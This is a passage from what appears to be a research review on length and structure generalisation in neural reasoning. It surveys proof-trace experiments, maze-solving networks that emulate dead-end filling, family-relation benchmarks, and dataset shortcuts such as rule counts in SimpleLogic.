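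An experimenter can avoid the problem by including equal numbers of provable and unprovable statements at every depth. Depth is harder to define for an unprovable statement, because it has no proof to measure. Vompa and Tammet point out that earlier work on if-then rules balanced unprovable problems by the depth of a backward search from the query. Most of those problems were still shallow for forward chaining, so a network could use forward depth to guess the answer. Vompa and Tammet instead defined depth as the number of rounds of forward chaining until the program either derived the query or found nothing new, and trained on 50,000 problems for each combination of depth and answer.

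With this design, networks with enough layers, trained on problems up to depth 6, did about as well without traces as with them at those depths, but did better with traces at depths 7 to 12. The contrast with the pigeonhole results may be due to the length of the traces. Vompa and Tammet's problems had at most 60 propositions, and their traces listed only the facts derived by forward chaining, whereas a pigeonhole trace can run to thousands of tokens.

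Al-Negheimish and colleagues also balanced the answers at every depth by pairing each provable query with an unprovable one, made by altering a single necessary fact. Guessing therefore always scores 50%. This exposed a growing bias in several models towards answering "unprovable". At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 91 of the 100 unprovable queries right but rejected 97 of the 100 provable ones. With the same error rates, it would have scored about 79% on a test with the mix of answers in PITA's pigeonhole problems.

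### Unfinished and invalid proofs

On the pigeonhole split, nearly half of the traces never reached an answer. Tong and colleagues stopped a model when it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens and counted the attempt as wrong. In one example, the model reproduced the correct proof for several thousand tokens and then numbered a proof state 100 instead of 59. It never finished, although the correct proof was much shorter than the limit.

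Unfinished traces do not explain the whole gap. The trace models correctly judged 58% of the false pigeonhole statements they answered, compared with 81% for the direct models.

A correct answer can also follow an invalid proof. Tong and colleagues used Lean to check the traces of one 7-billion-parameter model per split on 100 statements each. All 32 proofs that ended in "true" were valid in the or split, compared with 19 of 29 in the full split, 1 of 37 in the implication split and 0 of 15 in the pigeonhole split. Lean cannot certify a "false" answer in the same way, but it can check the steps of the search. In the implication split, only 39% of all correct answers, whether "true" or "false", came from traces that passed these checks. The accuracy of trace models on that split is therefore poor evidence that they learned to prove statements.

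The released models that Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested had the same weakness. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, but its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 of these cases. In 21 others, it named a provable fact as missing. The experimenters relied mainly on GPT-5.5 itself to analyse the summaries for these counts. OpenAI does not release the full reasoning traces.

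### A simpler task with the same reversal

To find out whether the reversal was specific to PITA, Tong and colleagues built a much simpler task based on transitive inference, such as concluding from "a implies b" and "b implies c" that a implies c. The task has B branches, each a chain of D symbols in which every symbol implies the next. No symbol implies anything in another branch. D corresponds to depth and B to breadth. The network must decide whether one given symbol implies another. The researchers train it on pairs up to k places apart and test it on pairs further apart.

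The network is a one-layer transformer with no positional encoding. A direct network is given only the two symbols, while a trace network also goes through the rest of the second symbol's branch before answering. The table shows how performance depended on B, D and the network's width H, the number of values that represent each symbol.

| | Direct | With trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs further apart than in training | falls as 1/B² | does not depend on B |
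| Greatest depth the network can learn | grows as H | grows as √H |
| Greatest breadth the network can learn | grows as H² | grows as H² |

The explanation starts from the finding that trained networks attend about equally to every symbol, so they work with an average that does not depend on order. Suppose one branch is a → b → c → d → e and k is 2. The trace network's input is a, c, a, b, d, e when the training question is whether a implies c, and a, e, a, b, c, d when the test question is whether a implies e. Both lists contain a twice and every other symbol once, so the network treats them alike. If it gets every training question right, it will also get the test questions right, however many branches there are.

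A direct network has no such help. It learns to say "yes" only to pairs up to k places apart, and nothing in training stops it from saying "no" to more distant pairs in the same branch. Each symbol also has B − 1 other branches with which to form "no" pairs. Tong and colleagues therefore suppose that training lowers the network's output by an amount β that grows in proportion to B. The network says "yes" when its output is positive. If the output for distant "yes" pairs averages y₀ − β with variance σ², then, once β exceeds y₀, a standard inequality limits the probability of a correct "yes" to

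σ² / (σ² + (β − y₀)²),

which shrinks as 1/B² when B is large. This is only a rough estimate, but accuracy did fall at about that rate for the most distant pairs, and nearly all the errors were wrong "no" answers.

Depth is harder for the trace network because its input grows with the branch. A "yes" differs from a "no" only in that one symbol appears twice among L symbols, and L grows with D. If each symbol is a random list of H numbers with variance 1, the numbers in the average of L symbols have variance 1/L for a "no" and (L + 2)/L² for a "yes". These become harder to tell apart as L grows, and no method can be right more often than ½ plus a multiple of √H/L. Doubling the depth therefore requires about four times the width. A direct network always receives two symbols, so it needs only twice the width, enough to keep the larger number of symbols distinct.

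This account explains only part of what happened on PITA. It assumes that the trace is already complete and correct, which rules out the most common failure on pigeonhole problems. Its results on depth concern whether a network can learn the training questions, and the trace models on PITA had learned theirs well. The task also needs less reasoning than it seems to, because a network can answer every question by checking whether the two symbols share a branch. The "no" questions always pair symbols from different branches and never reverse a pair, for example by asking whether c implies a. Tong and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ and offer the task as evidence that a similar reversal can occur outside PITA.

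### Training on long problems and testing on short ones

Generalising to shorter problems can also be harder than generalising to longer ones. Schlegel and colleagues found that networks trained on long proofs missed many short contradictions, and later work on syllogisms compared the two directions more closely. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) gave language models about 40 premises and a conclusion that followed from them, with invented words as nouns. In the premise selection task, the model had to list exactly the premises needed for the conclusion. In the contradiction task, it had to name a statement that contradicts the premises but would follow if the conclusion were false.

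The length of an inference is the number of "all … are …" premises it uses. For example, deriving "all a are d" from "all a are b", "all b are c" and "all c are d" has length three. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues sorted the inferences into seven types and fine-tuned models on all lengths, on all but the five shortest lengths of each type, or on all but the five longest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a small version of T5 and GPT-4o-mini.

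| Task and model | Short inferences, trained on all lengths | Short inferences, none in training | Long inferences, trained on all lengths | Long inferences, none in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise selection, T5 | 99 | 84 | 79 | 80 |
| Premise selection, GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 76 | 83 | 82 |
| Contradiction, T5 | 99 | 67 | 76 | 71 |
| Contradiction, GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 85 | 88 | 86 |

Removing the short inferences from training lowered scores on short tests by between 13 and 32 points, while removing the long ones lowered scores on long tests by at most 5 points. Long inferences are difficult even for a model trained on them, partly because the model must get every premise right, so this comparison needs the models trained on all lengths as a baseline. Without that baseline, T5's scores in premise selection, 84% on unseen short inferences and 80% on unseen long ones, would suggest that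 the long ones were the harder test.

These figures come from the best of three runs for T5 and the best of two for GPT-4o-mini. Picking the best run raises the scores by an unknown amount, so differences of one or two points mean little.

A lack of capacity cannot explain the failures on short inferences, since the same models scored 98% or 99% on them after training on all lengths. Some errors were mild, though. GPT-4o-mini often listed the right premises along with about five unnecessary ones, so a valid proof was still possible. Counting these answers as correct would raise its premise-selection score on unseen short inferences by 9 points, and by 26 points at the shortest length of each type.

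Vargas Guzmán and colleagues conclude that language models lack compositionality, by which they mean the ability to apply the rules behind a complex inference to its simpler parts. However, the results vary by type of inference. In premise selection, T5 still scored 99% on single chains such as the one from a to d above, but it fell from 96% to 35% on inferences of the form "all a are b, all c are d, some a are not d, so some b are not c", where chains of premises can replace each "all" sentence. On the same type, GPT-4o-mini fell from 91% to 20% in premise selection, but only from 96% to 90% in the contradiction task.

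Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*, made a similar comparison, averaging over three seeds. With ordinary fine-tuning on all lengths, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 97% on short inferences and 94% on long ones. Its score on short inferences fell to 71% when they were left out of training, and its score on long inferences fell to 81% when those were left out. The standard deviations across seeds were under 3 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the larger drop on short inferences. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters also lost more on short inferences than on long ones.

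Wrong answers tended towards the inference lengths seen in training. When the 7-billion-parameter model had trained on short inferences and was tested on long ones, 90% of its errors left out a necessary premise. When it had trained on long inferences and was tested on short ones, 23% did, and 28% contained all the necessary premises plus an average of six unnecessary ones.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried training in which each problem came with three solved examples of the same type of inference. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 90% on unseen long inferences and 76% on unseen short ones. Accuracy rose further, to 97% and 83%, when the solved examples at test time had the same range of lengths as the test problems, though the model then had examples of those lengths to work from.

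## Changing the structure of a problem without making it larger

A network can solve far larger problems than any it was trained on and still fail on small ones with a different structure. Mazes make this easy to test because an experimenter can change a maze's size, loops and starting point independently. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested two published networks this way in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. One solved mazes with 121 times the area of its training mazes, but got more than a quarter of small mazes wrong when the start could be anywhere.

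### Larger mazes, other starting points and loops

The two networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, trained on the same 50,000 mazes. Each maze is a 9×9-pixel image of a 5×5 grid of cells, with walls and passages between them. The network must output an image of the path from start to end, which counts as correct only if the path is valid and as short as possible. The training mazes had no loops, so exactly one path joined any two cells. The start was always at a dead end, a cell with only one exit.

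DT-Net and PI-Net both apply the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation on a larger maze, whereas an ordinary transformer is limited by its fixed number of layers. Knutson and colleagues tested the networks on 100 mazes at each size from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99, and with 3,000 iterations DT-Net solved all of them. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but did worse above 59 × 59. Its accuracy also depended on how many past states its solver could store. With a limit of 40, which seems to have been the original setting, it failed on every 49 × 49 maze, and raising the limit to 1,000 made it accurate again. Under the old setting, an experimenter could have mistaken a shortage of memory for a failure to learn the rule.

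The next test kept the mazes free of loops but allowed almost any cell to be the start. On 9 × 9 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Some of these starts were still dead ends, which DT-Net had handled perfectly, so its accuracy on starts with several exits was probably below 0.72. Accuracy fell further with each additional exit. More iterations did not help, and the failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew, so neither a lack of computation nor maze size explains the failures.

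Knutson and colleagues added loops to loop-free mazes by opening each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with a fixed probability. Both networks' accuracy dropped rapidly as this probability rose above zero. DT-Net's answers did not change after 30 iterations.

### Dead-end filling

The failures on loops make sense if the networks use dead-end filling, a simple procedure for solving mazes. It works as follows:

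1. Find every open cell that has only one open neighbour and is neither the start nor the end.
2. Fill in these cells, treating them as walls from now on.
3. Repeat until no such cell remains. The cells still open are the answer.

Suppose the path from the start S to the end G runs through cells A and B. A side passage leads from A to C, and C leads to two dead ends, D and E. The first round fills D and E. C now has only one open neighbour, so the second round fills it. This leaves S, A, B and G, which is the correct path.

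*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) uses dead-end filling as a reference procedure for mazes and explains why it solves any maze without loops. Filling a dead end can turn the neighbouring cell into a new dead end, so each side branch disappears from its tip inwards. The solution path remains because its cells always keep two open neighbours and the procedure never fills the start or the end. Maze size affects only the number of rounds.

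Opening the wall between D and B creates a loop through A, C, D and B. The first round fills E, but the procedure then stops because every other cell apart from S and G has at least two open neighbours. Its answer contains both the direct route from A to B and the detour through C and D. The same happens with any loop, because no cell on a loop ever becomes a dead end.

### Comparing a network's errors with a procedure's errors

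Dead-end filling therefore predicts when a network that uses it will succeed, when it will fail, and what its wrong answers will look like.

| Type of maze | Shortest-path search | Dead-end filling | DT-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, no loops, start at a dead end | correct | correct | correct |
| With loops, start at a dead end | correct | keeps the loops | usually keeps the loops |
| No loops, start with several exits | correct | correct | often wrong |

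Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and compared its output with DT-Net's. The two outputs were identical 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

DT-Net's wrong answers are better evidence of how it solves mazes than its correct ones. A loop-free maze has only one correct answer, so every correct procedure gives the same answer as dead-end filling. On a maze with loops, there are many ways to be wrong. Another network, IT-Net, answered one such maze with a valid path that was longer than necessary, whereas DT-Net kept the loops in its answer. If DT-Net were failing for an unrelated reason, it would be unlikely to repeatedly make the same errors as dead-end filling.

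PI-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling much less often, so the evidence that it learned the procedure is weaker. Its answers usually looked like those of dead-end filling with some segments missing. The comparison requires identical images, so one missing pixel counts as a complete mismatch.

The results on mazes with other starting points count against the simple conclusion that DT-Net learned dead-end filling. Dead-end filling treats side branches at the start like any others, so it would have solved all of these mazes. DT-Net may instead have learned to mark every neighbour of the start as part of the path, because in training the start had only one neighbour, which was always on the correct path. That rule would be wrong only when the start has several exits. This explanation fits the finding that many errors were in or next to the start cell, but it does not explain why some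 answers lacked large parts of the path.

Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net approximately learned dead-end filling. They say it "emulates" the procedure, meaning that the outputs agree, and note that a stronger test would compare the intermediate steps. Whether a network's internal state settles is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. On most mazes, DT-Net's state ended up alternating between two values while its answer stayed correct, whereas PI-Net's state always settled, even when its answer was wrong.

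### Training on mazes with loops

One possible remedy is to put loops in the training data. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net on 9 × 9 mazes with different probabilities of opening a wall. They also trained a network with a fixed depth of 30 layers and IT-Net, which is similar to PI-Net but easier to train.

Adding a few loops to the training mazes greatly increased accuracy over the whole set of test mazes, especially for DT-Net. A 9 × 9 maze has 16 walls that could be opened to make a loop, so raising the probability of opening each one from 0 to 0.01 gave about 15% of the training mazes at least one loop. Some improvement was to be expected, since most of the test mazes had loops too.

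However, the networks trained on mazes with loops were worse at generalising to larger mazes. DT-Net solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly when trained without loops, but did worse on them as its training mazes gained loops. The errors of the networks trained with loops also followed no clear pattern, and Knutson and colleagues could not match them to any known procedure. Larger mazes may be harder partly because they have more loops. At a probability of 0.01, a 9 × 9 maze gains an average of 0.16 extra passages, while a 49 × 49 maze gains almost six.

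Loops also complicate scoring, because a maze with loops can have several shortest paths. Maze-Hard, a common benchmark of 30 × 30 mazes, accepts only one of them as correct. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, found that every maze they checked in Maze-Hard's training data had at least 512 shortest paths. Exact match therefore partly measures whether a network has learned which directions the labelling program takes when paths tie. Published scores for five networks range from 74.5% to 89.2%, and some of the answers counted as errors may be equally short paths.

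*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) tests size and loops on separate benchmarks, using mazes of up to 201 × 201 for size and Maze-Hard for loops. Maze-Hard has its own training mazes with loops, so a good score on it does not show that a network trained only on loop-free mazes can solve mazes with loops.

### Family relations along a single path

Problems about relations between people can also change in structure without getting larger. In CLUTRR, a 2019 benchmark, networks must work out how two family members are related. Researchers usually train networks on chains of two to four given relations and then test them on chains of up to ten.

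Suppose that Ann's father is Bill, Bill's father is Carl, Carl's brother is Dan, Dan's daughter is Eve, Eve's brother is Finn, and Finn's mother is Gail. To find out how Gail is related to Ann, we can repeatedly replace two neighbouring relations with one:

- Eve's brother's mother is Eve's mother.
- Dan's daughter's mother is Dan's wife.
- Carl's brother's wife is Carl's sister-in-law.
- Bill's father's sister-in-law is Bill's aunt.
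- Ann's father's aunt is Ann's great-aunt.

*Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) uses a chain like this to show that the order in which relations are combined can matter. If we start from Ann's end, we find that Dan is her great-uncle and then need a word for her great-uncle's daughter. A network whose training didn't include this relation might get stuck there, although its training covered every relation needed to work from the other end.

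They also prove that when every rule combines two neighbouring relations into one, a relation between two people follows from the facts exactly when the rules reduce some path between them to that relation. A method that picks the right path and combines each pair of relations correctly can therefore solve a CLUTRR puzzle of any length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems Khalid and Schockaert compared, all trained on chains of two to four relations.

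| System | 5 relations | 10 relations |
|---|---|---|
| R5 | 99 | 98 |
| EpiGNN | 99 | 98 |
| Edge Transformer | 99 | 92 |
| LSTM | 98 | 78 |
| R-GCN | 97 | 45 |

R5 learns explicit rules and applies them along one path. Khalid and Schockaert's EpiGNN is a graph neural network, so it passes information between connected people. For each person, it keeps a probability for every possible relation to the person at the start of the chain. R-GCN is a more general graph neural network. The systems were within 2 points of each other on chains of five, but more than 50 points apart on chains of ten.

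The high scores depend heavily on the systems' design. When Khalid and Schockaert removed the requirement that EpiGNN's values be probabilities, its average accuracy over all lengths fell from 99% to 36%. A system built to combine relations in pairs already contains part of the governing rule, so its success is weaker evidence of what a network can learn from examples alone.

Large language models read CLUTRR as stories in English and usually have no special training on it. In *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* by Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024), OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 73.2% of 1,049 stories correctly at medium reasoning effort and 28.6% at minimal effort. When GPT-5 extracted the relations at medium effort and a logic program combined them, the score was 72.3%. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues also found puzzles whose official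 answers were wrong or incomplete, so not all of the 27% marked wrong for GPT-5 alone at medium effort were reasoning errors. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because the systems there received the relations directly and didn't have to find them in a story.

### Combining several paths

In many problems, no single path determines the answer. Suppose that a park is inside a city and that the city partly overlaps a flood zone. The park could then be outside the flood zone, partly in it or entirely in it. Suppose also that the park contains a lake and that the lake partly overlaps the flood zone. These two facts imply only that the park either partly overlaps the flood zone or contains all of it. Partial overlap is the only relation possible under both paths, so it is the answer.

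Khalid and Schockaert built two sets of problems of this kind, now known as STaR, one about regions in space, as in this example, and the other about intervals of time. R5 cannot solve such problems in general because it relies on one path at a time. EpiGNN can, because it works out the possibilities along each path and keeps those that all the paths allow.

The networks were trained on problems with one to three paths of two to four relations each. On the spatial problems, EpiGNN averaged 96% over all the lengths tested and 80% on the hardest problems, which had three paths of nine relations. The Edge Transformer, a transformer designed for reasoning about relations, also did well but fell behind on the hardest problems. Khalid and Schockaert gave R5 a score of zero on paths of five or more relations because it took more than 30 minutes. They did not check its answers, so these zeros do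 not measure its accuracy.

Training already included problems with three paths, so these results measure length generalisation on a richer type of problem. They do not show whether a network trained only on single paths could learn to combine several.

### Facts that are on no path

Sometimes the answer depends on a fact that is not on any path between the two things in the question. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) introduced the NoRA benchmark in *When No Paths Lead to Rome* to test such cases. In one example, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome, and goes to school with Eve. Under the rules, anyone with a schoolmate is underage and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome too.

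The path from Mary to Rome runs through John. Eve is not on it, but we need her to infer that John is underage. Otherwise, he might be an adult living away from his mother. A method that uses only the paths between Mary and Rome would miss this inference.

Das and colleagues measure difficulty partly by the number of off-path facts a proof uses. The training problems had at most two off-path facts and a proof depth of at most six. One test had deeper proofs, and another had proofs with three or more off-path facts. A problem can have several correct answers, such as "aunt" and "maternal aunt", and exact match requires all of them. The table gives exact-match scores, in per cent, for problems without ambiguous facts. Where the researchers tried several versions of a system, the table shows the one that scored best on the off-path test.

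| System | New problems like those in training | Deeper proofs | More off-path facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer | 80.0 | 82.2 | 11.0 |
| Relation-aware transformer | 80.0 | 49.3 | 9.4 |
| EpiGNN | 53.9 | 71.6 | 4.5 |
| R-GCN | 57.9 | 74.0 | 1.2 |

The Edge Transformer did as well on deeper proofs as on familiar ones but failed almost completely when it needed more off-path facts. Exact-match scoring somewhat overstates this failure. It scored 41% on the off-path test under a measure that gives partial credit, since it could often predict "aunt" even when it missed "maternal aunt".

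The good results on deeper proofs may also be misleading. Das and colleagues generated problems at random, and those with deep proofs tended to be easy in other ways, such as needing few off-path facts. When they held two other measures of difficulty fixed in a related test, one version of the Edge Transformer fell from above 80% at depth four to between about 20% and 60% at depth six.

The effect of off-path facts also depends on the rules. Das and colleagues built a second set of problems about drugs, genes and diseases, with 55 rules, compared with 284 in NoRA. On this set, one version of EpiGNN's score rose from 71.4% on problems like those in training to 77.2% on problems with more off-path facts, while the Edge Transformer's fell from 83.8% to 49.5%.

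### Whether the training data determined the rule

Whether it is fair to expect a network to handle structures absent from its training data depends on whether that data determined the rule. If two sensible rules agree on every training problem, the data provides no basis for choosing between them where they disagree. Knutson and colleagues say that the failures on loops are perhaps unsurprising, and they list the question of which changes are reasonable as a limitation of their study.

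The objection is convincing for mazes with loops. Dead-end filling and shortest-path search give the same answer on every loop-free maze, so no number of such mazes could favour one over the other. The training data also did not specify whether the network should show one shortest path or every cell that dead-end filling leaves open. DT-Net's failures on loops therefore show which rule it learned, but they are poor evidence that it failed to learn what it could have from its training data.

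Hoover and colleagues found the same thing in a much simpler model, which had only 18 parameters and was trained on loop-free 30 × 30 mazes. Its weights can be read directly and implement dead-end filling, which solved every test maze. The model solved none of the mazes in Maze-Hard, where choosing between the two sides of a loop requires knowing how far each cell is from the end. It also lacked the capacity to solve them, because it had nowhere to store distances. A version with 11 more parameters and a layer for distances, trained on mazes with loops, solved 99.9%.

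The objection is less convincing for starts with several exits, since dead-end filling and shortest-path search both solve those mazes. The training data also allowed stranger rules, such as marking every neighbour of the start, but no finite set of examples can exclude every strange rule. If that were an excuse, it would excuse every failure. Knutson and colleagues suggest that networks may learn the simplest procedure that fits the training data. By that standard, an extra rule for the start's neighbours seems unnecessary, though what counts as simple may differ between people and networks.

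For the networks trained on mazes with loops, the training data ruled out dead-end filling. Shortest-path search would have solved both the training mazes and the larger ones, so the networks' difficulty with larger mazes is evidence that they did not learn this method, at least for the networks that could run for more iterations.

Das and colleagues built test problems by combining training problems in NoRA v1.1, a version of their benchmark. Suppose one training problem uses the given fact that John is Mary's child to show that Mary lives in Rome. In another, the facts that Paul is Mary's child and that John is Paul's brother entail that John is Mary's child. Replacing the given fact in the first problem with the two facts about Paul makes a new problem whose answer is still that Mary lives in Rome. In general, if facts A and a fact f together entail an answer, and facts B entail f, then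 A and B together entail the answer. Two problems with two off-path facts each can be combined this way into one with four.

A network that can solve the training problems and use its own conclusions as if they were given facts can solve every test problem. Yet the systems did poorly when test problems needed more off-path facts than the training problems did. This is good evidence that they had not learned to apply the rules in new combinations, although they could fit the training data without treating conclusions like given facts.

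Giving a model the rules avoids the objection. Das and colleagues gave all of NoRA's rules and two solved examples to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. It was nearly perfect on problems with no off-path facts, but it solved none of those with three off-path facts and a proof depth of seven. It did slightly better on some deeper problems because it used a shortcut. NoRA has no direct rule that a sibling's sibling is also a sibling, so proving this takes at least four steps, but o3 did it in one. Every problem it solved beyond depth nine included this inference, so o3 needed fewer steps than the measured depth.

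## Drawing the same kind of problem in a different way

The tests described so far made problems larger or changed their structure. Zhang and colleagues kept the class of problems fixed and changed only how likely each problem was to appear. Their network got 95.5% of the deepest problems right when they came from the generator used in training, but 57.3% when problems of the same depth came from another generator. Both generators had the same governing rule and size limits, so these can't explain the drop.

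### The SimpleLogic problems

The class is called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives facts, rules and a query about one person, such as "Alice is shiny", "if shiny and proud, then combative" and "is Alice combative?" The adjectives are the problem's predicates, meaning properties that Alice either has or lacks. Unproved queries count as false, as in the puzzle about Bob. Every problem stays within these limits:

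- 5 to 30 predicates, taken from a list of 150 adjectives;
- at least one fact, and at most as many facts as predicates;
- at most four times as many rules as predicates;
- one to three premises in each rule, and no "not";
- a depth of 0 to 6.

A false query has no proof, so its depth is how far a backward search must go to find a dead end in every attempted proof.

If every problem in such a class is equally likely to be drawn, a network will train almost entirely on large problems, because they vastly outnumber small ones. With 30 predicates there are about 123,000 possible rules, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possible problems by roughly that amount. Zhang and colleagues calculated that over 99.99% of problems drawn this way would have 30 predicates and 120 rules, the maximum for both.

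### Rules first or labels first

Zhang and colleagues instead wrote two problem samplers. The rules-first sampler picks the numbers of predicates, facts and rules so that small problems are common too, then fills in the facts and rules at random and finds the answer by forward chaining. The labels-first sampler decides which predicates are true before choosing any facts or rules.

Either sampler could produce this small problem with predicates A to F:

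- Facts: B, C.
- Rules: if A and B, then D; if B, then E; if B and C, then F.

The rules-first sampler would draw these facts and rules and then work out that B, C, E and F are true. Nothing proves A, so nothing proves D either.

The labels-first sampler would first label B, C, E and F true and A and D false. It arranges the predicates in layers, here with A, B, C and D in the first and E and F in the second. The true predicates in the first layer, B and C, become facts. Each predicate in a later layer gets a rule whose premises come from the previous layer and share the predicate's label, such as "if B, then E". The sampler then adds random rules, but none that would prove a false predicate from true ones. It can add "if A and B, then D" because A is false, but not "if B, then D".

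Zhang and colleagues state that both samplers can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, but the labels-first procedure, as they print it, cannot produce some of them. For example, suppose that X is a fact, Y follows only from X, and Z follows only from X and Y together. X must be in the first layer and Y in a later one, but the sampler needs a rule for Z whose premises are all in the same layer. The rules-first sampler has no such restriction, so the problem affects only networks trained on labels-first problems. Even a problem that both samplers can produce may be so rare under one of them that it never appears in training.

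### Testing each network on the other sampler's problems

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on problems from each sampler, with the same number at every depth. That number is 80,000 in the 2022 version of their paper and 40,000 in the 2023 version. They also trained a network on a mixture of problems from both samplers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
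|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
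| Both | Altered labels-first | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The network trained on rules-first problems did almost as well on labels-first problems up to depth 2, but its scores fell steeply at greater depths. The network trained on labels-first problems was already failing on rules-first problems at depth 1. A network trained on both kinds scored high on both, but not on problems from a slightly altered labels-first sampler, which tended to give predicates more alternative proofs.

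The labels-first network's score on rules-first problems rises between depths 2 and 6, but the rise is misleading because the balance of true and false answers also changes with depth. In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment with the same dataset. Their results show that about 80% of the rules-first test problems are true at depth 0, but only 24% at depth 6. Always answering "false" would therefore score 76% at depth 6, more than the network's 69.2%.

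### What the capacity proof rules out

Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer after the first carries out a round of forward chaining. This shows that the trained networks did not fail for lack of capacity. Each predicate gets a signature, a random list of numbers that is easy to tell apart from the others. The first layer turns each rule into four slots, three for its premises and one for its conclusion, and each slot holds a signature and a truth value. If a rule has fewer than three premises, dummy premises that are always true fill the empty slots. A fact becomes a rule with only dummy premises.

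Each later layer first uses attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions in a text. Each premise slot looks for conclusions with the same signature and copies their truth value. The copied value is at least 0.8 if an earlier round has proved the premise and at most 0.2 if not. The layer then adds up the three premise values to get a sum s, and sets the truth value of the conclusion to

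10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three premises are true, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If any premise is still unproved, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0.

The trained networks had n = 12 layers, enough for n − 2 = 10 steps, while SimpleLogic problems need at most six.

### The number of rules as a clue

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to statistical features, and their main example is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable query unprovable, a property of logic called monotonicity. So in the rules-first data, the share of true answers rose from 49.9% for problems with 38 rules to 92.7% for those with 80.

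This pattern also appears in labels-first problems and in uniformly drawn ones, so it does not come from a mistake in the generator. Its strength differs between samplers, so a network that has learned how the number of rules relates to the answer under one sampler will make mistakes under another.

The number of facts is a clue for the same reason. A less obvious one is the branching factor, the average number of predicates in a rule when each fact counts as a rule with one predicate:

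(facts + total predicates in all rules) / (facts + rules).

For the problem with predicates A to F, the branching factor is (2 + 3 + 2 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 2. Problems with a higher branching factor are less often true, because a rule with more premises is harder to satisfy.

### Balancing the training set

To find out whether the networks used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rules-first data, in which about half the answers were true for each number of rules. They drew many more problems than they needed so that they could balance the answers without changing how common each number of rules was. Without the extra problems, discarding the surplus would have left 6,822 of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules but only 339 of the 2,322 with 80, giving the network little practice on problems with many rules.

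This is expensive when a feature predicts the answer well. Suppose that a share p of the problems with some number of rules have the more common answer. Balancing them keeps a share 2(1 − p), so the generator must draw

k = 1 / [2(1 − p)]

times as many problems to end up with the original number. At 92.7% true, k is about 7. Zhang and colleagues drew 5.6 million problems, ten times the original number, and balanced those with up to 80 rules, which made up 90% of the data. Balancing up to 110 rules would have taken about 56 million problems and 200 hours on a 40-core computer.

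The table compares the two training sets, using the percentage of correct answers at depth 6.

| Trained on | Tested on rules-first | Tested on balanced | Tested on labels-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The rules-first network lost about 7 points on the balanced problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this. But the network trained on balanced problems also did about 3 points worse on them than on ordinary rules-first problems, so the balanced problems may be slightly harder for other reasons. The remaining 4 or 5 points are better evidence that the rules-first network used the number of rules.

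Balancing also raised accuracy on labels-first problems by 11 points, but only to 68.1%. When Enström and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy rose 7 points, from 50.0% to 57.2%.

Removing several features together requires many more problems. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, and balancing them requires at least 5.5 times as many problems. For those that also have a branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75, the share rises to 97.5% and the multiple to 20. If they also have exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1% and the multiple is 55.6. Other combinations may require even more problems, and some features may be too complex for anyone to think of. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features is infeasible.

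This argument applies to removing features by discarding problems. An experimenter can also build true and false problems in pairs that differ by a single word, so that counts such as the number of rules are the same for both answers. No method can remove every feature that predicts the answer, because whether the facts and rules prove the query is itself a feature of the problem. But an experimenter may only need to remove the features that a network would learn more easily than the rule that determines the answer.

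### A sampler designed to remove shortcuts

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether better training data would help. Each problem consists of points joined by arrows, and the network must choose the next point on a path from a start to a goal. This is equivalent to finding the next step of a proof when every rule has a single premise.

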